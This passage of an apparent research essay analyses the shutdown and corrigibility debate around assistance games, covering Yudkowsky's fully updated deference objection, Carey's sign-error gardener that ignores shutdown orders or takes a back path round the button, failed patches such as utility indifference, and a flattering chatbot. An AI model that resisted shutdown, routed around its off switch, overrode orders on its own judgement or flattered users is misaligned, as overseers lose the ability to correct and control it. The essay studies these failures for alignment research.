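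That leaves uncertainty that no observation could resolve. An AI with this kind of uncertainty acts on the average of its possible goals, as the attic robot did when it had no way to learn more. Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of an agent whose goal depends on how a fair quantum coin landed inside a sealed box that an explosion then destroyed. It contrasts this agent with one that has a reason to study political history, because it values cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if it was the other way around.

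A goal can be hard for the robot to observe without being impossible to observe. The residents may not know what they want from the marsh until they have lived beside it for twenty years. A robot that has to learn from them would then have a reason to leave most decisions to them for a long time. This gives the residents influence over the marsh but not over the off switch, because the robot would still prefer watching them to being off, unless watching had serious drawbacks.

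### Whether the robot is right to resist

The numbers so far are the robot's expectations. The residents' actual outcome depends on whether the robot's candidate goals include their real one.

If they want a forest, farmland or housing, and the robot interprets their behaviour correctly, it resists shutdown and gives them a result worth 99 instead of 50. They lose control of the marsh, which they may mind, but they are better off by the model's measure. The definition of an assistance game assumes this case, since the human's goal is drawn from the same distribution that the robot starts with. Within the model, a robot that stops deferring once it has learned the goal is working as intended, as Hadfield-Menell accepted in the interview with Filan.

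Now suppose the residents want the marsh left as it is, but nobody thought to include this among the candidates. The robot watches them and settles on whichever of the three uses best fits what it sees, perhaps a forest, because they like to walk under the trees at the edge of the marsh. It still expects a result worth 99 and still guards its switch. For the residents, losing the marsh is worth −100, and switching the robot off would have saved the marsh.

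The robot makes the same calculation in both cases. When the residents run for the switch, an outsider would suspect that something is wrong with the robot's candidates. But the robot can only use this evidence to choose among those candidates, and all three favour staying on, so it concludes that the residents have made a mistake.

Yudkowsky's claim that uncertainty doesn't make an AI accept shutdown holds in both cases, but the claim that this is dangerous needs the second. On Arbital, he supports the claim of danger with a further premise, that with any prior anyone currently knows how to write down, the AI's final goal would probably be very far from what people want. This premise depends on the state of research. Yudkowsky reports that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for a suitable prior. The closest he knew of was coherent extrapolated volition, an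 informal idea that means roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. He doubted that anyone could write it down as a simple function of what an AI observes.

*Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a reader's question about the page, separates two things an AI needs to serve people. The first is knowledge of the world, including what people want. A capable AI will acquire this even if it has a bad goal, because it helps with deceiving them. The second is a rule for choosing the right goal from that knowledge. The designers have to supply this rule, and more knowledge doesn't correct it. If the rule picks the wrong goal, the robot can drain the residents' marsh even though it fully understands that they want to keep it.

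The robot also has a reason to protect the rule. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would resist an attempt to replace its prior with one that leads to a different final goal, just as an AI with a fixed goal resists an attempt to change the goal. So designers who found they had left something out could not count on the robot to help add it.

Yudkowsky's objection concerns large errors in the final goal, because he accepts that a wrong goal doesn't always lead to conflict. The best outcome for the AI may also be the best for people, or good enough that they don't object. The AI may have a limited task and no interest in anything beyond it. Or the difference may be so small that the AI would lose more by fighting than it could gain.

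He also concedes that if designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led to the right goal, they would have reduced the whole problem of aligning a superintelligence to building an AI with that prior. They could switch it on and let it improve itself at full speed. Such an AI would be a sovereign, a system that people trust to act on its own view of what is good, and it would not need corrigibility. The objection is meant for people who want a working off switch because they doubt that anyone can write such a prior yet.

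How much doubt should lead the designers to prefer a robot that defers depends on the stakes. In the example, when the residents reach for the switch, a robot that resists gains them 49 if their goal is among its candidates (99 instead of 50) and loses them 100 if it isn't. The designers should therefore prefer a robot that resists only if they are more than about 67 per cent sure that the candidates include the residents' goal. They also have to ask how sure they would be once the residents were reaching for the switch, which is more likely to happen when something has gone wrong.

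The designers can have this doubt about the robot, and Yudkowsky would like the robot to have it too. It would believe that its own reasoning about its goal will be wrong even after it has taken that fact into account. An ordinary Bayesian AI that sees people approach the button updates on what it has seen and then trusts its new conclusion. Yudkowsky compares the robot's position to that of the man in Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses. Unlike the man, the robot would have a way out, which is to shut down. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the puzzle, and Yudkowsky suggests them as a direction for research, but he doesn't claim that any of them yields reasoning an AI could use.

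### Which proposals Yudkowsky had in mind

On Arbital, Yudkowsky criticizes "the current explicit proposals" for using uncertainty about goals to make an AI corrigible, but he doesn't say whose proposals they are, and he mentions neither CIRL nor CHAI. The only proposal he names is inverse reinforcement learning, which he describes as having the AI assume that its true goal is correlated with whatever its operators' behaviour tends to maximize. That description fits the robot in an assistance game better than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't specify what the robot should do with the goals it infers.

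Yudkowsky wrote at least part of the text after the two Berkeley papers of 2016, since it includes the phrase "as of 2017", so he could have had them in mind. But he writes in a footnote that people first noticed the problem when they were analyzing an idea called historical-fact shutdown as a possible alternative to utility indifference. The objection therefore came from earlier work on the shutdown problem, and he then applied it to any scheme with the same structure.

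MIRI was more direct about Ryan Carey's paper, which its September 2017 newsletter introduced as a response to "The Off-Switch Game". Readers also connected Yudkowsky's page to this line of research. In *I’m sure Eliezer has written about this previously*, an online discussion of corrigibility, one participant names Hadfield-Menell's work among the approaches that "succumb to the problem of fully updated deference". Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) went further, presenting the page as MIRI's response to CHAI, and helped start a new round of debate. The page has since moved from Arbital to the discussion forum LessWrong, which announced the transfer in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, so many people now read the objection on a site where assistance games are a familiar subject.

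Yudkowsky attributes no particular claim to the Berkeley group, so whether his objection applies to an assistance game depends on what someone uses the game to show. It applies to the claim that uncertainty gives a capable AI a lasting reason to accept shutdown, but not to the proof that a robot has a reason to accept it in a single decision, when the human's choice is all it can learn from. Yudkowsky's AI and the Berkeley robot both try to maximize a goal that they learn from people. The main difference is that the Berkeley definition stipulates that the robot's prior is correct, while Yudkowsky expects designers to get the prior wrong.

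### Vendrov and Christiano on what the objection proves

Ivan Vendrov, who wrote a reply to the page, noticed that almost none of the alignment researchers he knew considered value uncertainty a promising approach, and that they most often gave fully updated deference as the reason. He thought this was a poor reason, though he didn't claim that the approach would work.

Vendrov first set aside the problem of a bad prior. He read Yudkowsky's example as one in which the AI gives the true human goal a probability of zero. He argued that anyone who favours value uncertainty already agrees that the prior must give the true goal some probability. Such a prior is easy to describe in the abstract. The Solomonoff prior, for instance, spreads probability over all computer programs and gives more to the shorter ones, so it covers any goal that a program can express. An AI that reasons with it may be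 impossible to build in practice, but Vendrov considered that a separate problem.

Vendrov then considered the case where the true goal is among the candidates, and asked whether the AI is right to think that shutdown would be bad for people. If it is right, people have no reason to want it off. If it is wrong, someone has to explain how such a capable AI came to hold a false belief. A bug in its code could be the cause, but a bug could ruin almost any approach to alignment. Vendrov took another explanation more seriously. Developers may select AI systems for how effectively they act and care less about whether their beliefs are accurate, because accuracy takes effort and developers who work on it may fall behind the others. He concluded that the problem of fully updated deference is a combination of two other problems, a misspecified prior and the competitive disadvantage of keeping an AI's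 beliefs accurate.

Vendrov's reading of the example is questionable. Yudkowsky doesn't say there that the true goal is missing, and the AI resists shutdown whether or not it is. Yudkowsky brings in the error in the prior later, as the reason to expect the resistance to do harm. But if Vendrov's point is about the harm, it agrees with Yudkowsky's concession that a good enough prior would solve the problem.

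The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Vendrov had set aside what people were worried about. Uncertainty doesn't by itself make an AI corrigible once the AI has updated on all the evidence, so designers still need a method of learning values that gives the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers think this is very difficult, because they expect that the prior will be wrong or that even unlimited data about human behaviour wouldn't single out what people want. They are interested in corrigibility because it might let them avoid solving this problem, and they take fully updated deference to show that value uncertainty won't let them avoid it.

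Christiano had argued earlier that inferring a person's goals stays hard even with unlimited data about their behaviour. He called this the easy goal inference problem, because it leaves out the difficulty of collecting the data. People make mistakes, so the same behaviour can come from one goal pursued well or another pursued badly. If a resident votes against a new footpath, the robot can conclude that she dislikes footpaths or that she misread the ballot. Watching her cast more votes helps only if the robot already has a good model of the mistakes she makes. Some of the Berkeley group's papers try to model human error realistically, but Christiano was not persuaded that they dealt with the main difficulty.

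Vendrov and Christiano agree about the mechanism but disagree about what to compare it with. Vendrov treats value uncertainty as a complete approach to alignment and judges it on the assumption that its main ingredient, a sound prior, is available. Christiano considers whether it works as insurance for designers who can't supply one. On that question Christiano's argument is stronger, because insurance is little use if it fails in the very case it was meant to cover. Vendrov's point still counts against anyone who presents the objection as proof that value uncertainty can't work at all.

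Another participant asked why anyone with a prior good enough to learn human preferences would put it straight into a superintelligent agent. It seemed safer to let it learn first and inspect what it had learned. The agent would then make no mistakes while still ignorant, and the designers could notice if it had settled on a forest.

Christiano saw two ways to remain optimistic about value uncertainty. One is to solve the hard problem of learning values. The other is to expect that AI systems will still have plenty to learn during the period that matters. He was less excited by the second, because the failures that worried him most, such as an AI killing everyone, are unlikely to come from realistic uncertainty about what people want. People obviously don't want to be killed, and an AI can learn this without deferring to anyone.

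Christiano also reported a conversation with Stuart Russell. As Christiano understood him, Russell accepted that inferring goals may be hard in the limit, but thought that cognitive science might keep up with progress in AI. Designers would then always have a prior that they were happy to let the AI of the day act on. Christiano found this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap, or if AI systems were doing much of the cognitive science themselves.

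## The objection that programming errors remove the reason to shut down

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in general terms that designers will probably give a robot the wrong prior. Two papers from 2017 modelled mistakes of this kind in games small enough to work out the consequences. The first came from the Berkeley group itself, and Ryan Carey's followed four months later, in September. In the first, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked how much a robot gains by using its own judgement about orders, and what happens to that gain when its model of the person is wrong.

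### What a robot gains by disobeying

Their model, which they call a supervision POMDP, is an assistance game in which the human only gives orders. A POMDP is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. At each step the human, who knows the goal θ, orders an action, and the robot either does it or does something else. The robot learns about θ from the orders. For most of the paper they assume that each step is a fresh choice, unaffected by the one before. Every action has features, such as its cost or speed, and θ is the set of weights the human gives to those features.

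Milli and colleagues compare a blindly obedient robot with one that estimates θ from all the orders so far and does whatever is best according to that estimate. They call the difference in expected reward the autonomy advantage.

Suppose someone wants coffee every morning but asks for tea by mistake 20 per cent of the time. Coffee is worth 10 to them and tea is worth nothing, so a robot that always obeys averages 8 a day. Another robot starts with no idea which drink the person prefers, but it knows how often they slip, so it brings whichever drink they have ordered most often. It also averages 8 on the first day. By the third day the majority of orders is right 90 per cent of the time, so the robot averages 9, and eventually it brings coffee every day and reaches 10. If the person asks for the wrong drink 40 per cent of the time, the obedient robot averages 6, while the other averages 6.5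 on the third day and again eventually reaches 10. When the person makes more mistakes, the second robot ends up with a larger advantage over the obedient one but takes longer to learn what the person wants.

Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot has a correct model and acts on the posterior mean, its average estimate of θ, it never does worse on average than an obedient robot. The best robot obeys every order only if the human is rational. As it learns, it obeys fewer orders, until it follows only those that match what it would have done anyway. It then closely resembles the fully updated robot in Yudkowsky's objection, and the Berkeley group proved that it is the best robot available as long as its model is correct.

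### Robots with missing features

Milli and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the model is right. They thought it "almost certain" that a robot's models of human preferences and behaviour would be wrong, and tested two kinds of error.

The first error is a wrong estimate of how often the human makes mistakes. This does no harm to a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the orders so far most probable. If it overestimates how erratic people are, it scales up all its estimated weights together, and the ranking of the actions stays the same. The supposedly optimal robot also uses a prior, and the same error can change its behaviour because it relies more on the prior when it overestimates the noise in the orders. The cruder maximum likelihood method is therefore safer against this error. It is also safer on the first order, which its robot is at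 least as likely to follow as any other robot of this type.

The second, more serious error is a wrong list of features. In the simulations, the robot chose from 10 actions at each step, the human cared about 10 features, and the computer drew the features and their weights at random. Some robots had the right list, some had extra features that didn't matter to the human, and some were missing features.

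The robots with extra features still did better than an obedient robot, and they obeyed more than they would have with the right features. The robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than an obedient robot.

An example in the paper shows why. The robot can take three actions, which score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features it knows about. Suppose the choice is between three loaves of bread, and the features are softness and sweetness. The owner orders the middle loaf because the other two contain sesame and a child in the house is allergic to it. Whatever weights the robot gives to softness and sweetness, one of the other loaves scores at least as well as the middle one, and nearly always better. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake, even on its first day, when it knows nothing else about the owner. A longer list of features would give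 the robot more possible explanations for the order.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a robot with missing features can end up "confidently wrong" and never really recover. Filan asked whether a robot given a baffling order could tell if the human was being irrational or knew something the robot couldn't see. Hadfield-Menell replied that at least in some cases it can't. Christiano raised the same difficulty about inferring goals from behaviour.

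Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period as a partial remedy. The robot obeys the first ten orders, but also works out what it would have done if each order had been the only one it had heard. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features nearly always agrees with a single order, so if the robot often disagrees, its list of features is probably wrong and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without a trial when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The shopping robot would fail this test, so it would keep obeying and buying the middle loaf.

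They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that until then designers must make sure robots err on the side of obedience. Otherwise, they warned, the advantage of giving robots autonomy can easily turn into regret that they disobeyed.

### A robot with a sign error

Carey changes this model in two ways. The reward function in the robot's program may differ from the human's, and in some states the human can order the robot to shut down. For each game, Carey asks whether any strategy gives the human a net gain on average.

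The first game has no shutdown button. Imagine a robot gardener that can either mow the lawn, which is worth 1, or clear the whole garden. Clearing is worth 2 to an owner who doesn't care about the wild flowers and −50 to one who loves them. The two kinds of owner are equally likely, and the robot assigns them equal probability. Clearing is therefore worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 1 if the owner loves the flowers and 0 if not. The programmers have a 90 per cent chance of entering this formula correctly. Otherwise they enter a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot values clearing at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The robot doesn't allow for the possibility that its formula is wrong. It also assumes that the owner gives the best order at least 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

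A correctly programmed robot does what the owner orders. The faulty one clears the garden whatever the owner orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and the owner loves the flowers, which costs 50, or 2.5 on average. The other 95 per cent can't make up for this, since they are worth at most 2 each. The owner's best possible result is

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

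Now suppose that on the way to the flowers, the robot passes a point where the owner can order it to shut down, and that shutting down is worth 0. If the robot still decides for itself whether to obey, nothing changes, because 2 and 54 are also more than 0.

The order doesn't even give the robot a reason to reconsider. According to the robot's formula, shutdown is a mistake for both kinds of owner. Both are equally likely to order it by accident, so the order carries no information about θ.

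Yudkowsky's robot stops deferring because it expects to learn everything it needs. The gardener is still as unsure of its goal as it was at the start, but both of the goals it considers favour clearing the garden. In "The Off-Switch Game", a robot has a positive incentive to wait only if it thinks its action might do harm. The gardener has no such incentive, because it is uncertain only about how much good clearing the garden will do.

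The sign error is dangerous because the faulty robot is certain that its formula has the right sign. A small doubt about the sign would be enough to stop it from clearing the garden. Suppose the robot allowed a 1 per cent chance that the sign was wrong, and expected the owner to pick an order at random one time in a hundred. Before hearing any order, it would value clearing the garden at about 27. An order to mow would make sense only if the sign was wrong and the owner loved the flowers. Hearing that order would raise the probability of both being true from 0.5 to 50 per cent. Clearing would then be worth about −11, so the robot would mow the lawn.

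Hadfield-Menell described to Filan how a robot could end up with something like a wrong sign without a contrived mistake. Two players in an assistance game can do very well by agreeing on a code. For example, a person in a maze could use left and right turns to spell out what they want instead of trying to solve the maze. This conveys far more than a demonstration would, but if the robot interprets the code differently, there is no limit to how badly it can do. With many codes, a small change would make the robot minimize what the person wants.

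In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell also argued that this kind of error is more worrying than others, because a robot can correct mistaken beliefs about physics by observation, but by default nothing it observes will correct a wrong objective.

### Repairs that fail

The programmers could hard-code the shutdown, so that the robot stops when told to without weighing up the order first. Carey shows that this makes the game worth playing. The owner can always order the robot to mow, and shut it down if it heads for the flowers. This policy is worth 1 with a correct robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. An owner who also lets the robot clear the garden when the flowers don't matter gets 1.45.

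It works only if the robot has to pass the point where it can hear the order. Suppose there is also a back path where it can't hear the order. The faulty robot knows that it will have to stop if told to, and that owners sometimes give orders at random. This risk lowers the robot's expected value by less than 0.1 out of 28, but the back path has no disadvantage, so the robot takes it. The owner's best result is then −1.05 again.

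A correctly programmed robot on its way to clear the garden would rather go past the owner, because this gives the owner a chance to stop it if the order was a mistake. The robot assigns a small probability to such a mistake, which would mean a loss of 50. This is the incentive from "The Off-Switch Game" working as intended, and changing one sign in the program reverses it.

Carey then tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is 100, both the faulty robot and the correct one go straight to the button and switch themselves off, so neither tends the garden.

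The compensation used in utility indifference is a subtler reward, here equal to what the robot would expect to receive from the button onwards. It gives the robot no particular reason to go past the button, so even the smallest difference in reward between the two paths determines which one it takes. If the back path reduces its reward by 0.01, the robot goes past the owner, who can stop it. If the back path increases its reward by 0.01, perhaps because the robot can use the parts of the button for something else, it takes the back path.

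| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Value to the owner | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot judges shutdown orders for itself | Ignores the order | −1.05 at best | Shut down when the button is pressed |
| Hard-coded shutdown, no way round | Shuts down | 0.9 with the simple strategy | None |
| Hard-coded shutdown, free way round | Goes round | −1.05 at best | Don't prevent the button from being pressed; build only machines that obey it too |
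| The same, with 100 for shutting down | Switches itself off | 0 | Don't press your own button |
| Indifference, going round costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 with the simple strategy | None |
| Indifference, going round gains 0.01 | Goes round | −1.05 at best | Don't prevent the button from being pressed; build only machines that obey it too |

Soares and colleagues set these conditions for a shutdown button in 2015. The condition about building other machines also applies here, because a robot that avoids the button is in much the same position as one that turns itself into a machine without a button by removing the parts that respond to it.

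The programmers could also try to keep the robot exactly indifferent at every moment, but then it would often have no preferred action. Carey considers letting the human break the ties, but points out that the robot would face a tie whenever it could shut down. It would therefore defer to the human on everything, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved.

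### A switch that survives the programmers' mistakes

Carey chose a sign error for simplicity, and writes that a wrong prior or a badly chosen discount rate could cause similar trouble. For uncertainty to make a robot reliably corrigible, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Nobody can do Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and goals, so real programmers will use shortcuts. Those shortcuts would have to be free of bugs and let the robot learn what matters in every future situation where its goals might differ from people's. People want a shutdown button in case something like this goes wrong. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" until programmers can meet all these requirements.

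The trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues would catch the gardener's sign error if the game had enough rounds for a trial. An owner who loves the flowers keeps ordering the robot to mow, but mowing is never the best choice under the faulty formula. The robot would disagree with one order after another and go back to obeying. If the owner doesn't care about the flowers, the trial would miss the error, but the error does no harm in that case.

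Carey accepts that a trial stops a robot from carrying out a bad plan if the rest of its model is sound, but gives an example of an error that a trial can't detect. Suppose a laundry robot registers both cool and hot washes as "wash", and runs the hot cycle whenever it decides to wash. Its owner always chooses the cool wash. The robot predicted "wash", so it gets a perfect score, passes the trial and then shrinks the woollens every week. If the action it failed to recognise were shutting down, it would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

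The Berkeley group had another approach, inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan. The robot treats its programmed reward function as evidence of what the designers want, rather than taking it literally. A company that makes household robots might test a reward function in a warehouse full of mock living rooms until the robots behave well there. A robot that knows this can infer that the function works in rooms like those, and stay unsure about anything the mock rooms didn't contain. This gives the robot some of the doubt the gardener lacked. But the programmers still have to write the code that draws the inference, and they can make mistakes there too. As Carey puts it, a system that deals with only some forms of misspecification will be incorrigible with respect to the others.

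Carey would therefore make shutdown depend on as little code as possible. A small module, simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously, would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else. The rest of the robot would have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. This would have to hold even if the programmers had made large mistakes in the prior, the reward function or the list of actions.

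A shutdown override is easy to add. The robot's incentives towards the override are harder to get right, because they depend on the code that may contain the mistakes. The gardener with the hard-coded shutdown has a sound module, but it walks round the back to avoid the place where the module would work. Carey thinks it "quite feasible" to describe a system that meets all the requirements within the CIRL framework, but doesn't describe one. The proposal narrows what the programmers must verify, but it doesn't solve most of the problem that Soares and colleagues posed.

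It also shows that Carey wasn't trying to get rid of assistance games. MIRI likewise reported that the paper showed how to use CIRL to state the corrigibility problem formally. Carey concluded that a system that learns its utility function still needs further lines of defence, and that designers might provide them by building the system in separate modules.

### Whether the criticism fits its target

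Carey says Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim that a robot's uncertainty about what to value gives it an incentive towards corrigibility, in the sense of Soares and colleagues, and an incentive to accept redirection insofar as redirection is valuable. Both attributions are fair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a CIRL formulation "naturally leads to corrigible incentives", though they also recommended their model for analysing an incorrigible robot. They didn't claim that the incentive would survive a fault in the program, and Carey doesn't say they did. Carey grants that their theorems apply if the prior and the reward function contain no errors.

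Strictly speaking, the faulty gardener isn't playing an assistance game, because the definition gives both players the same reward and the gardener is maximizing a different one. The result is about what happens when programmers try to build the robot from an assistance game and fail.

Adam Gleave, who wrote *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* with Rachel Freedman, thought the two sides had often talked past each other. As far as Gleave knew, Hadfield-Menell and his CIRL co-authors never believed it solved corrigibility under the assumptions Carey introduced. Their publications support this. Four months before Carey's paper, Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had published simulations in which a robot with the wrong model should have obeyed but didn't.

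MIRI's announcement is less careful than the paper. It describes four scenarios in which CIRL violates the four conditions for corrigibility. In Carey's games, a robot that only infers what its owner wants breaks the first condition by ignoring the order to shut down. The robot breaks the other conditions only after Carey adds a hard-coded shutdown, a reward of 100 or a form of utility indifference. None of these was part of the Berkeley proposal. Carey does mention in the summary that the failures occur when designers apply "typical patches".

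Carey extended the Berkeley results to the off switch. Milli and colleagues had shown that a robot with the wrong model disobeys too much, and had measured the damage in lost reward. Carey showed that the same kind of error can make a robot avoid its switch, and that the obvious repairs don't reliably prevent this. Milli and colleagues recommend a robot that obeys at first and gains independence by passing a test, whereas Carey recommends a shutdown mechanism that keeps working after the robot has passed.

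Gleave remarked that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. The gardener's first game, the one without a button, allows a rough comparison. A robot that simply followed orders would never use its formula, so a sign error wouldn't matter, and it would earn 1.5 on average if its owner made no mistakes. With no risk of a sign error, a robot that used its own judgement would earn more than the obedient robot once the owner gave the wrong order about 2 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent risk, the owner would have to be wrong more than 11 per cent of the time. For a real machine, the result depends on how likely such errors are and how much harm they do, which Russell and the critics dispute.

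In the discussion under Freedman and Gleave's post, one commenter argued that misspecification, meaning an error in the robot's model of human behaviour or its prior over human values, matters more than human irrationality. In this view, irrationality does little harm if the robot knows exactly how the human is irrational. One of the post's authors agreed that errors in the human model are a severe problem, and thought it "categorically impossible" to eliminate them without fully simulating human minds. This author preferred to look for systems that can tolerate such errors, possibly by staying uncertain about which model of people is correct.

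## Russell's reply that a sound prior never becomes certain of a terrible goal

Russell and Yudkowsky argued directly about fully updated deference in October 2022, when Scott Alexander explained the objection on his blog Astral Codex Ten and published their comments. Russell thought the objection worked only against a robot with an absurd prior, while Yudkowsky thought it worked against any prior that anyone knows how to write.

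### The exchange

Alexander retold the objection as a short sketch. People try to build a robot that pursues their preferences, but get one whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. They tell it to accept shutdown, because they know the colour and it doesn't. The robot asks them the colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and starts making red paperclips. Alexander called the example deliberately outrageous, but thought the same reasoning applied to a robot whose goal was 1 per cent or even 0.1 per cent away from the right one.

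Russell replied that the argument "simply seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal". The robot in the sketch is certain of a terrible goal, which Russell said could happen only if its designers had given it a prior that assigned zero probability to people wanting anything but paperclips in one of three colours. The robot in an assistance game starts from a weak prior, which spreads probability over a wide range of goals, and converges gradually. In the meantime it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. Russell thought the sketch showed only that a robot with a fixed goal doesn't want people to switch it off, which nobody disputed.

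Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't have to be certain to stop learning. It stops when it expects to lose more by gathering evidence than it would gain from it. Suppose the robot in charge of the marsh is 90 per cent sure that the residents want a forest and 10 per cent sure that they want farmland. Planting a forest now is worth 90 on average. A survey that settled the question would raise this to 100, but if carrying it out would lose 12, the total would be only 88, so the robot plants the forest without it. Because the robot can foresee that it will stop learning, it resists shutdown from the start. Yudkowsky still expected any rule that people can currently state to lead the robot so far from human values that maximizing the average of its remaining goals would destroy everything people care about.

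They also disagreed about whether anyone could build such a robot. Alexander had written that developers train modern AI by rewarding good results, and that this process has no natural place for uncertainty about a goal. Russell objected that this was true only of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, already uses an old-fashioned search through possible moves. Yudkowsky conceded that developers can train a system to pursue a clear goal in an artificial world like a board game, but said they don't know how to make it pursue real paperclips rather than a webcam image of paperclips.

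Alexander had also complained that although designers of assistance games no longer have to write down human values, they still have to write down the rules for inferring them, and get those rules right the first time. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do it in their head, but someone who writes down an algorithm and proves it correct has made real progress.

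Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that looking for one is progress towards a sovereign. But he argued that it isn't progress towards an off switch. Even a sovereign with a perfect rule wouldn't let people edit the rule, and a robot with a line of code missing wouldn't let them restore it. The published exchange ends with this argument, and Russell's comments there don't address it.

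Alexander did not pick a winner but said the answer depends on whether the robot can end up with an "uncorrectably wrong model" of what people want. Yudkowsky is right if it can, and Russell is right otherwise.

### Whether watching is harmless

Russell also applied the off-switch game to a robot that could avoid shutdown in order to learn more. In this case, the robot's proposed action is to do nothing and keep observing. Russell argued that the robot should propose this and let people decide, unless it already knows what they will decide. People might well refuse if the robot was using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Russell saw no problem with the robot continuing to observe if this was guaranteed to be harmless.

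Yudkowsky's robot watches in order to act later, so the value it places on staying switched on includes the value of the forest it will eventually plant. A guarantee that watching is harmless would also have to guarantee that the forest is harmless, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

Russell's claim that the robot will let people decide also depends on how reliable it thinks they are. In the example of the marsh, the robot expected staying on to be worth 49 more than shutdown. Give it some doubt, say a 1 per cent chance that staying on would turn out 100 worse than shutdown. If the residents make the wrong decision with probability e, leaving the switch to them changes the expected value by

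0.01 × 100 × (1 − e) − 0.99 × 49 × e ≈ 1 − 49.5e

The robot therefore lets them decide only if it thinks they are wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this trade-off in 2016, and it leaves a robot with well-founded doubts willing to defer. Whether the robot still has such doubts when it needs them depends on its prior.

### What updating does when the truth is missing

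Russell is right that a robot whose prior includes the true goal won't become certain of a terrible one, and such a robot can recover quickly even if its prior starts out badly wrong. Suppose the residents want the marsh left alone, and the robot's prior gives that goal a probability of one in a million. If the minutes of each town meeting are ten times as likely under that goal as under any other, nine meetings bring the odds to about a thousand to one in its favour.

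A robot whose prior excludes the truth becomes just as confident. Imagine that it plants flower beds in a park and asks passers-by whether they like them. It considers two hypotheses, that 90 per cent of people approve or that 60 per cent do. In fact only half do. After 50 approvals in 100 answers, the evidence favours the 60 per cent hypothesis by

(0.6⁵⁰ × 0.4⁵⁰) / (0.9⁵⁰ × 0.1⁵⁰) = (0.24 / 0.09)⁵⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²¹

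Even if the robot had started with odds of a million to one in favour of 90 per cent, it would now be practically certain of 60 per cent. If a flower bed is worth 10 to someone who likes it and −12 to someone who doesn't, the robot values each new bed at 1.2, but the real average is −1. Planting more is worthwhile under both of its hypotheses, so it has no more reason to stop than Carey's gardener with the wrong sign.

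This follows from a general result that Berk published in 1966. As *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) explains, the posterior ends up on whichever candidates are closest to the truth. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true rate q and a predicted rate p is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This comes to 0.02 for the 60 per cent hypothesis and 0.51 for the 90 per cent one. Each answer adds the difference, about 0.49, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the 60 per cent hypothesis, so a hundred answers multiply those odds by about e⁴⁹. The closest candidate is the one that best predicts what people do, but pursuing it may not give them a good result.

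Adding more candidates helps only if they are close to the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves the same kind of convergence for extremely large families of models. Even the Solomonoff prior, which Vendrov suggested, doesn't avoid this problem, because any practical substitute for it has to leave something out.

The robot can even become certain when it has no good reason to prefer either candidate. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a learner that allows only for rates of 20 and 80 per cent when the true rate is close to 50. If the true rate is exactly 50 per cent, both candidates are equally bad, but a chance result of 55 to 45 is enough for the learner to favour one of them at odds of a million to one. In a sample of 100, a split at least that uneven happens more than a third of the time.

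Updating only compares the candidates with each other, so a designer could add a separate check of whether the winning candidate predicts well. If the park robot had 500 approvals in 1,000 answers, it could calculate that, at a true rate of 60 per cent, the chance of so few approvals is less than one in a billion. The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed is a check of this kind.

However, a robot's own actions can hide the misfit. If it drains part of the marsh every spring, it never sees what the residents would do with an untouched marsh. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study this with an idea from economics, the Berk–Nash equilibrium. There, the learner's action is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit to the evidence that action produces. For instance, a chatbot that can't tell approval from accuracy may flatter its users, receive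 approval, and conclude that flattery is correct.

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six families of language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and a small version of GPT-5. They found that the models switched between safe and unsafe behaviour at thresholds instead of gradually becoming safer as the rewards for safety increased. The models weren't playing assistance games and had no off switch, so the results are evidence about how wrong beliefs persist, and only indirectly about shutdown.

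### When a wrong goal predicts everything

A check on predictions also cannot detect a wrong goal that predicts people's behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such goals always exist if the robot doesn't know how people make decisions.

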